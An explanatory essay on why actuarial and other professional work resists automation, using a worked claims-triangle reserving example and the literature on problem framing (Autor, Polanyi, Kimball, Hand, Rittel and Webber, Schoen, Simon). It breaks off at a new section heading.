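# Why Actuarial and Other Professional Work Is Hard to Automate: Turning Messy Problems into Formal Models

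## What does an actuary do, and what would automating it mean?

An actuary estimates the cost of uncertain events, such as car accidents, storms, illnesses or unusually long retirements. Most actuaries work for insurers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 30,200 actuarial jobs in the United States in 2023, 78% of them in finance and insurance. A candidate may need up to seven years to reach associate, the lower of the two professional grades, and typically several more to become a fellow.

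Actuaries usually deliver a number, so their job looks like calculation from the outside. Computers took over calculation long ago, yet the profession still exists. One common explanation is that most of the work has always been deciding what the problem is, repairing the data and choosing a model, which are much harder to automate. If that is right, it probably applies to a good deal of other professional work too. Testing the explanation first requires clear definitions of "the work" and "automate".

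### Prices, reserves and pensions

The most familiar actuarial product is the price of an insurance policy. An insurer has to decide what to charge a 22-year-old driver before anyone knows whether that driver will crash. Its managers need a price that is profitable but competitive, and in the US, state officials may examine the result. The traditional American test, as Insurance Journal (2021) quotes it, is that a rate should be "not excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". If the price is too low, premiums won't cover claims, and if it is too high, customers overpay or leave. A price can also be right on average but unfair, because two groups of drivers with the same expected costs pay different amounts. Actuaries take the wording of this test seriously. When the Casualty Actuarial Society, the US professional body for property and accident insurance, rescinded the statement containing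 it in 2021, actuaries who represented regulators and consumers pressured the society into reversing its decision within weeks.

A loss reserve is the money an insurer sets aside to pay what it still owes on claims from past events. Someone hurt in a collision this year may still be in treatment, or in court, five years from now. Actuaries commonly estimate the reserve from a claims triangle, a table of payments by accident year and years since the accident. The insurer puts the estimate in its accounts, its managers use it to judge how the business is doing, and a prospective buyer may use it to value the company. If the reserve is too small, the insurer overstates its profits and may go on selling policies too cheaply until the bills arrive. A reserve that is too large ties up money the insurer could have used elsewhere.

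The third product, a pension valuation, estimates what a pension scheme's promises will cost, and therefore how much the employer must pay in. In July 2026 Dunsire and Crombie (2026), in *Teachers Pension Scheme E W 2024 Actuarial Valuation Results*, advised the British education secretary to introduce a revised employer contribution rate from April 2027. These rates can change a lot. Loughborough University's page *Local Government Pension Scheme (LGPS) valuation* reports that the university's employer rate fell from 25.8% to 12.4% after the 2025 valuation, with no change to anyone's pension. On a payroll of £10 million, that would cut the employer's annual payment from £2.58 million to £1.24 million.

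A lawsuit in Alaska gives some idea of what an actuary's mistake might cost. The board that runs the state's public pensions sued its former actuary, the consulting firm Mercer, for malpractice, and in 2010 Mercer agreed to pay $500 million. State officials believed this was by far the largest settlement of its kind, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Retirement Management Board Settles Lawsuit Against Former Pension Actuary* (2010). But the amount is limited evidence of how much harm Mercer caused, because the state also blamed falling stock markets and rising health care costs for the pension shortfall in that announcement, and Mercer admitted no fault under the Alaska Department of Law's *Settlement Agreement* (2010).

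### Five stages of the work

All of these products rest on a formal model, which describes a situation in defined quantities and rules so that someone can calculate an answer. For example, if 6 drivers in 100 make a claim each year and the average claim costs £4,000, a year's cover costs the insurer 0.06 × £4,000 = £240 per driver, before expenses and profit. The US Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in force since October 2020, defines models somewhat more broadly, to include non-quantitative ones, but the parts are the same. Data and assumptions go in, a processing step transforms them, and a results step turns the output into something a business can use.

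The multiplication is trivial, so anyone who disputes the £240 will dispute the 6 and the 4,000, asking which drivers and years they cover and what counts as a claim. We can divide the whole job into five stages.

1. Framing the question. Problem framing means deciding which question to answer, which quantities matter and what counts as a good answer, before any calculation. For reserves, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007) lists what an actuary should identify: the purpose of the estimate, the claims and expenses it covers, whether to subtract money the insurer will recover from others, and the intended measure, which might be a mean, a median or a deliberately high figure.
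2. Preparing the data. Data preparation means finding, joining, correcting and defining records so that a model can use them. It includes asking whether old records are still a guide to anything. If an insurer's staff have changed how they handle claims, the payment history describes a process that no longer exists. Trainees often start at this stage, by compiling data.
3. Choosing the model and its assumptions. For reserves, the Actuarial Standards Board expects actuaries to consider several methods, and to explain themselves if they rely on only one for anything important.
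4. Calculating. The inputs go through the model and an answer comes out.
5. Explaining and signing. Actuaries present their findings to executives, officials, shareholders and clients, few of whom could check the mathematics. Then comes sign-off, a qualified person's formal acceptance of responsibility for the work.

Two sensible framings of the same problem can give different numbers. Suppose a handful of lawsuits could prove extremely expensive but probably will not. The mean cost is then well above the median, and both are correct answers to different questions. The Actuarial Standards Board warns that the phrase "best estimate" does not specify which one the actuary intends.

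Assumptions matter just as much, and pensions show this most clearly. To compare a payment due in thirty years with money today, an actuary divides it by a growth factor based on an assumed annual rate, called the discount rate. At 3% a year, a £10,000 payment thirty years away counts as about £4,120 today. At 2% it counts as about £5,520, roughly a third more, though only the assumed rate has changed. The Scottish Public Pensions Agency, in *Public service pension scheme valuations*, describes this rate as the main driver of what public employers will pay from April 2027. The UK government fixes that rate, and the actuaries take it as given. For the assumptions that do vary by scheme, the Government Actuary's Department, in *Civil Service Pension Scheme Great Britain 2024 Actuarial Valuation Assumptions*, considers how much each one matters to the contribution rate, how erratic or unreliable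 the past data are, and how far the recommended change would move the result. It ranks the assumptions by importance based partly on earlier sensitivity tests (changing one input to see how far the answer moves) and partly on "actuarial judgement".

The stages do not run in strict order. An actuary may choose assumptions that each look reasonable, run the model, and get an absurd answer because every assumption was slightly off in the same direction. The Actuarial Standards Board therefore tells actuaries to judge the assumptions partly by the output, which takes them from the fourth stage back to the third. Still, practitioners divide the work into much the same stages. The teachers' pension valuation comes with separate reports on approach, data and assumptions alongside the results. *Control, Collaboration, Augmentation* (Ingram and Yeung, 2026) lists the points in a project where a good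 mentor is useful, which include not calculation but planning, data review, assumption setting, model choice, interpretation, documentation and presentation.

### What "automated" can mean

A task is one piece of work, such as matching two sets of claim records. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. People who argue about whether AI will automate actuaries often confuse the two, and "automated" has at least three meanings.

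Automation in the weakest sense means that a machine does one task. Spreadsheets automated most actuarial arithmetic decades ago, and the people who used to do it by hand continued with the other stages of the work.

In a much stronger sense, automation means that a machine does the whole job and a person reviews it. Someone gives the machine the request and the raw files, it produces a finished valuation, and a qualified person checks and signs it. This still takes an actuary, though perhaps one where there used to be five. How many remain depends largely on how long the checking takes, and checking a reserve properly can mean redoing a fair amount of the work.

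Full automation means that no person is needed, so technical ability is not the only question. US pension actuaries, for example, typically need a federal licence, so even an AI system that valued pension schemes flawlessly would face a legal barrier. Ingram and Yeung think the obstacle is more fundamental than licensing. AI "cannot take responsibility", they write, and so cannot be the one that decides. They also hold that it lacks the experience and emotional grounding for real judgement. The argument about responsibility would hold even if AI gave better answers than any actuary, whereas the one about judgement is a prediction about the quality of those answers, which tests could show to be wrong.

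### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

Well before the current AI models, economists had a theory of which tasks machines would take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to program them. This distinction has little to do with how hard the task is for humans. Long division is routine, while driving in city traffic, which most adults manage without much thought, was non-routine in 2003.

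Autor and colleagues' examples of routine and non-routine tasks span the actuary's five stages. They class calculation and record-keeping as routine. They class persuading people as non-routine, along with forming and testing hypotheses, which is close to what an actuary does when framing a question or choosing a model. Data preparation includes both kinds of task. Adding up a column of payments is routine, but they expected computers to make activities such as "responding to discrepancies" more valuable, because cheap processing gives people more output to query. In general, they predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine analysis and communication.

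Autor and colleagues explain why nobody can write down the rules for some tasks by drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi observed that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully state as rules is usually called tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced reserving actuary might glance at a column of payments and suspect that the claims department changed its procedures two years ago. The actuary could name a couple of clues, but probably could not describe a procedure that a programmer could code.

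Autor later named the idea Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper about employment. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that it isn't a paradox. It is a constraint on how easily people can automate things, and the interesting question is how firm that constraint is. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, a reply to Autor's paper, raises the related question of whether knowledge that nobody has codified so far could ever be codified.

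The argument from tacit knowledge, that no machine can do a task if nobody can state its rules, also assumes that machines work only from stated rules. That was a fair description of nearly all commercial software in 2003, and Autor and colleagues hedged it with "at present" and a bracketed "yet". In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as a technology that had so far played little part. Today's AI models are neural networks, so they can learn a task without anyone writing down its rules, provided there are enough examples of people doing it. Machines now drive through city traffic and read handwritten cheques, both of which the 2003 paper gave as examples of non-routine work.

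So non-routine work may still be automatable, even when an actuary cannot explain the hunches behind it. The argument supports only the narrower claim that much of the judgement in framing a reserve or repairing its data may leave few written traces, which would give a model little to learn from.

A machine also doesn't have to work the way a person does. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work even though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

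### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that framing problems and working with data protect jobs like the actuary's from automation has a stronger and a weaker version, and people tend to defend the weaker one when someone challenges the stronger.

The strong form of the claim has two parts: framing and data preparation take up most of an actuary's hours, and machines cannot do them. Either part could be false while the other is true. Surveys or time records could settle the first. The second is meant to hold even with better models or better access to a company's files. The strong form therefore implies that a machine could not do the whole job even under review, because the reviewer would see a competent answer to a question the machine had no way of choosing correctly.

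The weak form of the claim is that framing and data preparation currently limit automation. This can be true even if they take up less than half of an actuary's week. If framing took a tenth of an actuary's hours but only a person could do it, the rest of the work still could not begin until that person had finished. The weak form could also be true in 2026 and false two years later.

The claim could also be right that actuarial jobs are hard to automate but wrong about the reason. Suppose AI systems framed questions and cleaned data as well as a good actuary, but insurers still employed actuaries because the law required a human signature or a nervous board of directors wanted one. The obstacle to automation would then be in the fifth stage.

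## How does a messy insurance question become a formal model?

In this invented example, a motor insurer asks its actuary how much to set aside for accidents that have already happened. After some work, the actuary has a table of ten numbers. The standard calculation then takes a few minutes with a calculator and gives a reserve of £119.4 million. But different, equally plausible assumptions about the insurer give £76.5 million from the same table, and further arithmetic on those ten numbers can't show which assumptions are true.

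### From claim files to a table

An insurer records claims individually, so someone has to decide which row and column of the claims triangle each payment belongs in. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for trainee actuaries, spends four chapters on gathering and understanding this information before explaining any estimation method.

In one of her examples, a driver's one-year policy began on 1 December 2007, the driver had a car accident on 15 November 2008, and the insurer heard about it on 20 February 2009. The claim belongs to 2007, 2008 or 2009, depending on whether the actuary sorts claims by policy, accident or report date. North American actuaries mostly use the accident date, and so does the invented example. Even when claims are sorted by accident date, "2008" may not mean January to December, because a self-insured organisation may use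 its own financial year.

The insurer closed this claim in March 2010, having paid $26,000. It reopened the claim in January 2011 and had paid a total of $49,000 when it closed it for the last time in 2012. If its staff had logged the reopened claim as a new one, dated from the reopening, an actuary sorting claims by report date would have put the last $23,000 under 2011 instead of 2009 and underestimated the cost of 2009's claims. Insurers also count claims differently, and may count a crash that injures two people and wrecks a car as one claim or three.

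Labels can also mislead, because their meaning varies between reports. In a finance department's report, "reserves" usually means everything the insurer still expects to pay, including on accidents that nobody has reported yet. In a claims department's report, it usually means only the case estimates, which are claims handlers' estimates of what the insurer still has to pay on each known claim. Some outside firms that handle claims use the word for case estimates plus everything paid so far. In September 2009, the insurer in Friedland's example had paid $2,000 and its handler expected it to pay another $30,000, so the entry under "reserves" could have been $30,000 or $32,000.

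Suppose the invented insurer's claims system shows payments of £159 million on the latest year's accidents, while its accounts show £156 million. The actuary asks around and learns that the insurer changed computer systems during the year and that staff copied some claims across twice. Without the duplicates, the claims system also shows £156 million. Deleting suspicious records until the claims system matches the accounts would be a bad general rule, because a mismatch can have other causes. Actuaries around the world have used the checklist in Berquist and Sherman's 1977 paper, *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing*, which says that a mismatch frequently reveals a piece of the business that nobody had realised was missing.

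The actuary also has to know whether the payments are before or after reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Suppose one motorway pile-up accounts for £10 million of the £156 million, and a reinsurer covers everything above £4 million on any single accident. The insurer has paid claimants £156 million, but the reinsurer owes it £6 million of that, so the same cell is 156 before reinsurance and 150 after it. Both figures are correct, and which one the actuary should use depends on what the reserve is for.

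Suppose the insurer wants the figure before reinsurance. The finished table shows total payments to date, in millions of pounds:

| Accident year | By the end of that year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 | 165 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | 181.5 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | 180 | | |
| Year 4 | 156 | | | |

### The chain-ladder calculation

The chain-ladder method fills in the empty cells by assuming that payments on recent accidents will grow as payments on older ones did. By the end of year 1 the insurer had paid 100 on that year's accidents, and a year later it had paid 150, so payments grew by a factor of 1.5. The factor was also 1.5 for year 2 (165 ÷ 110) and year 3 (180 ÷ 120). Over the next twelve months payments grew by a factor of 1.1 for both accident years with enough data (165 ÷ 150 and 181.5 ÷ 165). After that they didn't grow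 (165 ÷ 165 = 1.0).

Year 4 has all of this growth ahead of it:

156 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.0 = 257.4

The insurer has already paid 156 for year 4, so it needs a reserve of 101.4 for that year. Payments for year 3 should grow from 180 to 198, which requires another 18. Years 1 and 2 need nothing, so the total reserve is 119.4.

The data work affects the answer. The result for year 4 would have been 97.5 instead of 101.4 if the actuary had used the after-reinsurance figure of 150, and 103.35 if nobody had spotted the duplicates.

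Real tables are much less tidy. Growth factors differ from one accident year to the next, so the actuary has to choose how to average them, perhaps over three or five years, or without the highest and lowest. Friedland calls the selection subjective and says two actuaries may differ materially. Payments also take longer to finish. In her figures for all US private car insurers combined, payments grow by a factor of about 1.7 in the first step, and she still allows for a little growth after ten years.

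The last factor matters more than it seems to. The 1.0 in the invented table is based on a single observation, and there is no data on what happens later. If a few serious injury cases eventually added 2% to each accident year's total, the reserve would have to rise by about 16, to 135.4, because the 2% applies to the totals for all four years.

### One table, two reserves

First-year payments rose from 100 to 110 to 120, so the actuary would have expected about 130 for year 4. The actual figure was 156, 20% more than expected.

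The insurer may have sold 20% more policies than the trend implied. In that case there were more accidents, but the cost of each will grow as usual, and the figure of 119.4 still holds. This assumes that the new customers resemble the old ones. If the extra policies cover delivery vans, whose claims might take longer to settle, the old growth factors could be wrong for them.

Alternatively, the claims department may have introduced a new process that pays small claims sooner. In that case the accidents are no more numerous or expensive than expected, and the insurer has just paid 26 earlier than it used to. Year 4 should end up where 130 would have led:

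130 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.0 = 214.5

The insurer has already paid 156 of this, so year 4 needs a reserve of only 58.5, and the total reserve is 76.5. The original calculation was 42.9 too high because it multiplied the early payments as though they came from extra claims. Both explanations could also be partly true. If the insurer sold 10% more policies and the new process accounts for the rest, the total reserve is about 98.

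Nobody can tell from this table which explanation is right, even using year 3. The insurer made its second-year payments on year 3 accidents while the new process was running. A general speed-up would probably have pushed those payments above the usual pattern, and they came in at exactly 1.5. But the new process is for small claims, and if the insurer pays most of those in the first year anyway, year 3 would look normal under either explanation.

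A five-minute call to the claims department might answer the question. Berquist and Sherman list 18 questions for the head of claims, including whether there have been any "noticeable changes in the rate of settlement of claims recently". The actuary should then check the answer, because managers sometimes announce a faster process that their staff never really adopt.

Friedland illustrates this checking with a car insurer she calls XYZ, whose managers told the actuary that they were settling claims faster. One test is to divide payments to date by the sum of payments and case estimates, a ratio that should rise if the insurer is paying sooner. After 12 months it was 0.181 for accidents in 2002 and 0.183 for accidents in 2008, so the speed of payment seemed unchanged. But the managers had also been pressing for higher case estimates, which would lower the ratio and could hide faster payments.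 The actuary then asked for the number of claims. After 12 months XYZ had closed about 15% of the claims reported for 2002 and 27% of those for 2008, which supported the managers' account.

The case estimates were harder to interpret. The average estimate on claims still open after 24 months roughly tripled, from about $14,000 for 2002 accidents to $42,000 for 2007 accidents. Handlers might have become more cautious, or the insurer might have closed small claims sooner, leaving the expensive ones open. Friedland sends the actuary back to the claims department to find out how much of each had happened.

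At the invented insurer, the numbers of policies sold and claims closed would probably distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the missing knowledge may therefore be ordinary data in another table, but the actuary has to realise that the table is worth asking for.

Changes like these seem to be common. Popular reserving methods assume that most drivers of claim costs stay the same from year to year. Weber, Van Slyke and Russo, in *Loss Reserve Testing*, write that this assumption "more often than not is clearly violated", though they were arguing for a different approach and had reason to stress the point.

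### Adjusting for a change in payment speed

An actuary who knows that payments have sped up can restate the older rows as if the insurer had always paid at the new speed. The invented insurer's new process raises first-year payments by a fifth, so the first column's 100, 110 and 120 become 120, 132 and 144. The first growth factor falls from 1.5 to 1.25 (150 ÷ 120), and year 4 comes to 156 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 214.5, the same answer as before.

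In practice nobody hands the actuary a figure like "a fifth". Berquist and Sherman's method works it out from the number of claims the insurer has closed:

1. Estimate how many claims each accident year will eventually produce, and calculate what share of them the insurer had closed after one year, two years and so on.
2. Take the most recent shares as the standard.
3. Calculate how many claims the insurer would have closed in earlier years at that standard.
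4. Estimate what it would have paid on that many claims, using a curve that relates the number of closed claims to the amount paid.

The actuary then projects the restated table in the usual way.

In their example, an insurer had begun settling car injury claims more slowly. It closed about 52% of 1969's claims by the end of 1969, but only 43% of 1976's by the end of 1976. At the 1976 pace, it would have closed 3,327 claims in 1969 instead of 4,079, and paid about $1.4 million instead of $1.9 million. Restating the older years this way made their payments grow more after the first year, which raised the projections for recent years. The average reserve estimate from payment data rose from $35.3 million to $42.5 million.

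Berquist and Sherman also had an estimate based on payments plus case estimates. They thought it was too high because handlers had become more cautious. Correcting for this lowered it from $43.5 million to $40.6 million. After the corrections, the gap between the two approaches narrowed from $8.2 million to $1.9 million. That is some evidence that the corrections were right, though both estimates could still be wrong in the same direction.

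The choice between a mean and other measures comes up for case estimates too. A lawyer might think a claim has a 20% chance of costing $1 million and an 80% chance of costing nothing. Friedland notes that some insurers would record the most likely amount, $0, some the average, $200,000, and others the maximum, $1 million. An actuary can work with any of these conventions, as long as the insurer sticks to one or tells the actuary when it switches.

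A change of this kind prompted the 1977 paper. Sherman (2010), in *Updating the Berquist Sherman Paper*, recalls that the head of claims at the US car insurer GEICO became its president around 1971 and had case estimates set at the lowest amount instead of the most likely one. Applying the old growth factors to these lower estimates would have made projections too low. By early 1976 GEICO was close to collapse. Its reserves looked about $500 million too low, as much as its entire surplus (assets minus liabilities).

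The adjustment for payment speed has its own weakness, which affects the invented insurer. The method treats the first 43% of claims closed in one year as comparable to the first 43% closed in another. If a new process speeds up only small claims, the early closures include more small claims than before, and the comparison fails. When priorities shift between small and large claims, Berquist and Sherman advise splitting the claims by size and analysing each group separately. The actuary therefore needs to know which claims the insurer is paying faster.

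### What professional standards require

Actuaries have to check their data but generally don't have to audit it. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (2016) sets out US practice on choosing, reviewing and using data, and on relying on data from other people. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) explains that an actuary who prepares data for other actuaries should apply the relevant parts of the standard as if they planned to use the data themselves.

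Friedland says the usual requirement is to have suitable procedures for verifying that the data are reliable and sufficient for their purpose. She suggests comparing the data with the accounts and the previous analysis, and looking for odd values such as large negative payments. She also wants the actuary to find out how the insurer defines each item instead of guessing from its name.

These checks might all miss the new payment process. US actuaries who sign an opinion on an insurer's reserves often state that they evaluated the data for "reasonableness and consistency". According to the *Property and Casualty Practice Note* (2010), this normally means that the actuary either found no figures outside the range of reasonable possibilities or significantly inconsistent with one another, or adjusted for any they found. The 156 passes this test easily. It accurately records what the insurer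 paid, and the error comes from assuming that it will grow like the figures above it.

The requirements on assumptions therefore matter more here. Under the US reserving standard, No. 43, actuaries should consider whether conditions have changed in ways the data may not reflect, such as changes in the practices of claims staff. Friedland reports that Australian law requires an actuary's signed report to include an opinion on the assumptions and on the relevance, appropriateness and accuracy of the information behind the valuation. An actuary who follows these rules will look for something like the new payment process, but must still recognise it and decide how much to adjust for it.

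### Which steps could follow a rule?

Software can do the arithmetic, and it can do most of the Berquist-Sherman adjustment once someone has decided to use that method. It can calculate the share of claims closed, fit the curve and restate the table. It can also run several methods side by side and flag that year 4 is 20% above trend.

It can also test the methods on past data. Berquist and Sherman did this for the car injury claims and found that simple averages of past growth factors would have underestimated the next year's payments per claim by about 6% on average. They warned that the changes behind such an error might not continue, so correcting for it automatically could make the estimates worse.

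Much of the data preparation could also follow rules, such as finding likely duplicates or comparing totals between systems. Some of it no longer needs explicit rules. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, had a small language model from 2024 read descriptions of workplace injuries and record the body part and the cause. On 100 claims they had labelled themselves, the model's answer fell in the right category 91% of the time for body parts and 83% for causes. The claims were synthetic and the newest models are much stronger, so the exact percentages matter little. But the model's answers came in 224 different wordings for body parts alone, and people decided which eight categories would be useful for predicting costs.

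In the invented example, only a few decisions need outside knowledge. Someone has to find out whether the insurer wants the reserve before or after reinsurance, why first-year payments jumped, whether the new customers resemble the old ones, and how long serious injury claims last. Together, the answers can change the reserve by tens of millions of pounds. Once those are settled, any competent person or program would get the same result from the multiplication.

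Berquist and Sherman open their paper by insisting that reserving can't be reduced to a "cookbook" of rules. Their appendices come closer to one than this suggests, with standard questions for each department, a list of common problems, and even a request for every bulletin from the last five years that describes changes in claims procedures. The invented insurer's new process might well be in such a bulletin, and a machine that had the bulletin could in principle connect it to the 156. If only the claims manager knows about the process, the machine would need some way to get that information from the manager. It would also have to identify the speed of past payments as relevant to how much the insurer owes, which is more a matter of framing the problem than of having access to files.

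## Is choosing the problem a different skill from solving it?

In the invented reserve example, an actuary who mistook faster payments for extra claims would get the reserve badly wrong without making an arithmetical error. This is misframing, which means solving a different problem from the one intended, perhaps without error. Several writers on statistics, planning and the professions have treated choosing the problem as separate from technique, and some think technique can't do it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought that ordinary problem solving was enough to choose the problem. If he was wrong, machines could become much better at solving problems without getting any better at choosing them.

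### Right answers to the wrong problem

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third kind, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

In one of his cases, a geneticist wanted to compare how many mutations gamma rays and neutrons cause. About 7% of the radiation in the neutron experiment was really gamma rays, so the geneticist cut the recorded neutron doses by 7% and asked a statistician to compare mutations per unit of dose. The statistician did so correctly, but the count still included mutations caused by the gamma rays in the neutron experiment. One question about the correction would have exposed this error. The remedy was a model that estimated the effects of gamma rays and neutrons together.

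Kimball blames such errors on poor communication and thinks preparation, patience and persistent questioning would prevent most of them. On this view, framing is mainly a matter of diligence. His evidence is four cases, mostly from his own experience. He also points out that these errors become known only when someone corrects them, so nobody can say how common they are.

Questioning the client works if the client knows what they want. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, argues that researchers often haven't stated their question precisely enough for anyone to answer it. He imagines two researchers who compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car by testing two cars of each. He chose unrealistic numbers to keep the sums easy:

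| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First car, miles per gallon | 1 | 2 |
| Second car, miles per gallon | 4 | 2 |
| Average miles per gallon | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average gallons per mile | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The English researcher averages miles per gallon and prefers type 1. The French researcher averages gallons per mile, following the metric convention of fuel per distance, and prefers type 2. Neither has made a mistake. If each car gets 10 gallons, the type 1 cars travel 10 + 40 = 50 miles in total and the type 2 cars only 40. If each car has to travel 100 miles, the type 1 cars burn 100 + 25 = 125 gallons in total and the type 2 cars only 100. Hand thinks drivers usually have a distance to cover, which favours gallons per mile. The researchers could not have discovered this by testing more cars, because it is a fact about drivers.

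Hand also gives real examples, including a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers. Among patients who completed the treatment, 11 of 18 recovered on drug 1 (61%) and 13 of 15 on drug 2 (87%). Another 11 patients in each group dropped out because of side effects, and counting them as failures lowers the recovery rates to 38% and 50%. The higher rates show how well the drugs work for people who can tolerate them, while the lower rates show what a doctor can expect when prescribing them. Drug 2 has the higher recovery rate either way, but if 20 of its patients had dropped out instead of 11, its rate with dropouts counted would have been 37%, slightly below drug 1's 38%.

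### Wicked problems and problem setting

Hand's researchers could settle their question by thinking harder before they calculate. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that some problems can't be settled this way, such as where to put a motorway or how to reduce crime. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky. A "tame" problem, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, has a clear goal, and everyone can tell whether someone has reached it.

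Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. The most important here is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the way people describe it depends on the solution they have in mind. Someone who thinks poverty comes from a lack of skills will look for the problem in schools, and someone who thinks it comes from poor health will look in hospitals. A wicked problem also has no definite end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and they can't build a motorway just to see how it works.

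Rittel and Webber apply this to optimisation models, which search for the best option within given limits. An analyst first has to decide which options to consider, what the limits are and how to measure success. Rittel and Webber regard these decisions as the wicked part of the problem, and probably more essential than the search.

By their criteria, a loss reserve is fairly tame. The insurer can eventually compare the total claims it paid with the estimate, and the actuary can revise the estimate next year. Setting a price is more wicked. An insurer, its customers and state officials may disagree about whether a price is unfairly discriminatory, and they could not use later claims data to settle who was right. So the wicked-problem argument applies to only part of an actuary's work.

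Schoen (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, a chapter of his book *The Reflective Practitioner*, extended a similar argument to the professions in general. He uses "problem setting" to mean defining the decision to be made, the ends to achieve and the means available. Engineers can use established techniques to build a road well once they know which road to build. Deciding which road to build involves geography, money and politics, and if people want conflicting things from the road, there is not yet a problem for the techniques to solve. Schoen concludes that problem setting is necessary for technical problem solving but "is not itself a technical problem".

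He also thought formal models had a poor record outside undemanding areas such as inventory control, and had generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice. This was a broad judgement of 1960s and 1970s software, and he doesn't support it with a count of successes and failures. His description of how experts go wrong is more useful. They may describe a situation in a way that fits the technique they know, like an industrial engineer who simplifies the description of a factory to make it easier to analyse. An actuary who ran the chain-ladder method on the invented table without calling the claims department would be making much the same mistake.

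### The argument in three steps

None of these writers puts it in exactly this form, but the core of their case is roughly:

1. Anyone competent can check a calculation against the model's rules.
2. Nobody can check from inside the model whether it fits the situation.
3. So judging the fit takes knowledge of the situation and of what the answer is for.

The first step holds for the chain-ladder method but is less certain for large problems. Simon points out that chess has a best move in principle, but no player can calculate far enough to find it, so chess programs maximise an approximate score instead. Someone then has to judge whether the approximation is good enough, even though the rules of chess are explicit.

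The second step needs more qualification, because a bad fit sometimes produces visible signs. In another of Kimball's cases, an engineer gave a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and said his method missed anything smaller than 0.7. The statistician gave him a paper on estimating averages from samples with the small values missing. When the engineer followed its instructions, one of his results fell far outside the range of the paper's table, so he went back to the statistician. The 19 numbers turned out not to be a sample. The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and measured how the concentration fell. The elapsed time determined the size, and the percentages still suspended were his real data.

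Here, working through the wrong model exposed the mistake. Berquist and Sherman's tests of reserving methods on past data can do the same for actuaries. But an odd result only shows that something is wrong, not what would be right, and often a wrong model produces no odd result. Nothing in Kimball's account suggests that the neutron calculation looked strange, and both explanations fit the invented claims triangle equally well.

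The third step follows, but it combines two requirements, knowledge of the situation and purpose. Anyone who has the knowledge can pass it on, for example by mentioning that the claims department now pays small claims sooner. Purpose is different, because two people who agree on every fact may still want different things.

Neither requirement amounts to a separate skill. An actuary who hasn't heard about the new payment process is uninformed rather than unskilled. If there is a skill, it is knowing what to ask, and people learn some of that on the job, as rules. Kimball says that consultants in science and engineering soon learn to question any "correction" made before they see the data, which would have been enough in the neutron case. Hand mentions a suggestion that statisticians need at least three years in a field, after their degree, to become competent there. If that's right, they have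 a lot to learn, but it could all be ordinary knowledge.

### Simon's reply

Simon argues that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that people deal with ill-structured problems by turning them, piece by piece, into well-structured ones. This is probably the strongest reply to Rittel and Webber, although Simon wasn't answering them and doesn't cite their paper, which came out the same year.

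Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a family size or number of rooms, but nobody has a definite test for a good design or a list of the possible ones. The architect never works on the whole house at once. The design divides into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure includes utilities such as heating. Heating is a well-structured problem because the architect can remember or look up the requirements, which are to keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, with walls that lose heat at a known rate. The design as a whole stays ill-structured, but the architect is always working on a manageable part of it, and noticing one feature of that part brings the next relevant fact to mind.

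This fairly describes what the actuary did with the invented table. The actuary noticed an unexpected jump, thought of possible reasons for it, and found that each reason suggested something easy to look up. Policy analysts have also developed systematic procedures for problems they call wicked, and Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* presents these alongside their other methods. The existence of these procedures doesn't prove that they work well, but it is evidence against the idea that problems can't be structured methodically.

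Simon concedes that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. So he might have accepted the first half of the strong claim about actuaries, that framing and data preparation take up most of the work, but rejected the second, that machines can't do them.

Simon concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms to handle ill-structured problems. The main thing missing from the programs of his day was a very large memory of facts that might become relevant. Today's language models come much closer to having one, though they acquired it by training on enormous amounts of text, and Simon was writing about stores of information whose format a designer would control. His argument gives a reason to expect that such models can learn to frame problems, but tests are needed to show how well they do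 so now.

Simon's account is weakest in explaining how people choose their goals. He also describes the design of a British battleship, in which the First Sea Lord set out the desired speed, range, guns and armour, and some fourteen departments helped to settle the details. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, but their requirements overlapped, and officials had to meet and agree on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship". Dividing up the problem had shown them where the conflicts were, but they still had to decide how much speed was worth giving up for armour. Simon could reply that the navy's priorities are just more information for the designers. That works if the navy already has a complete set of priorities, but it may discover some of them only when it has to choose.

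### What counts as a good sales lead?

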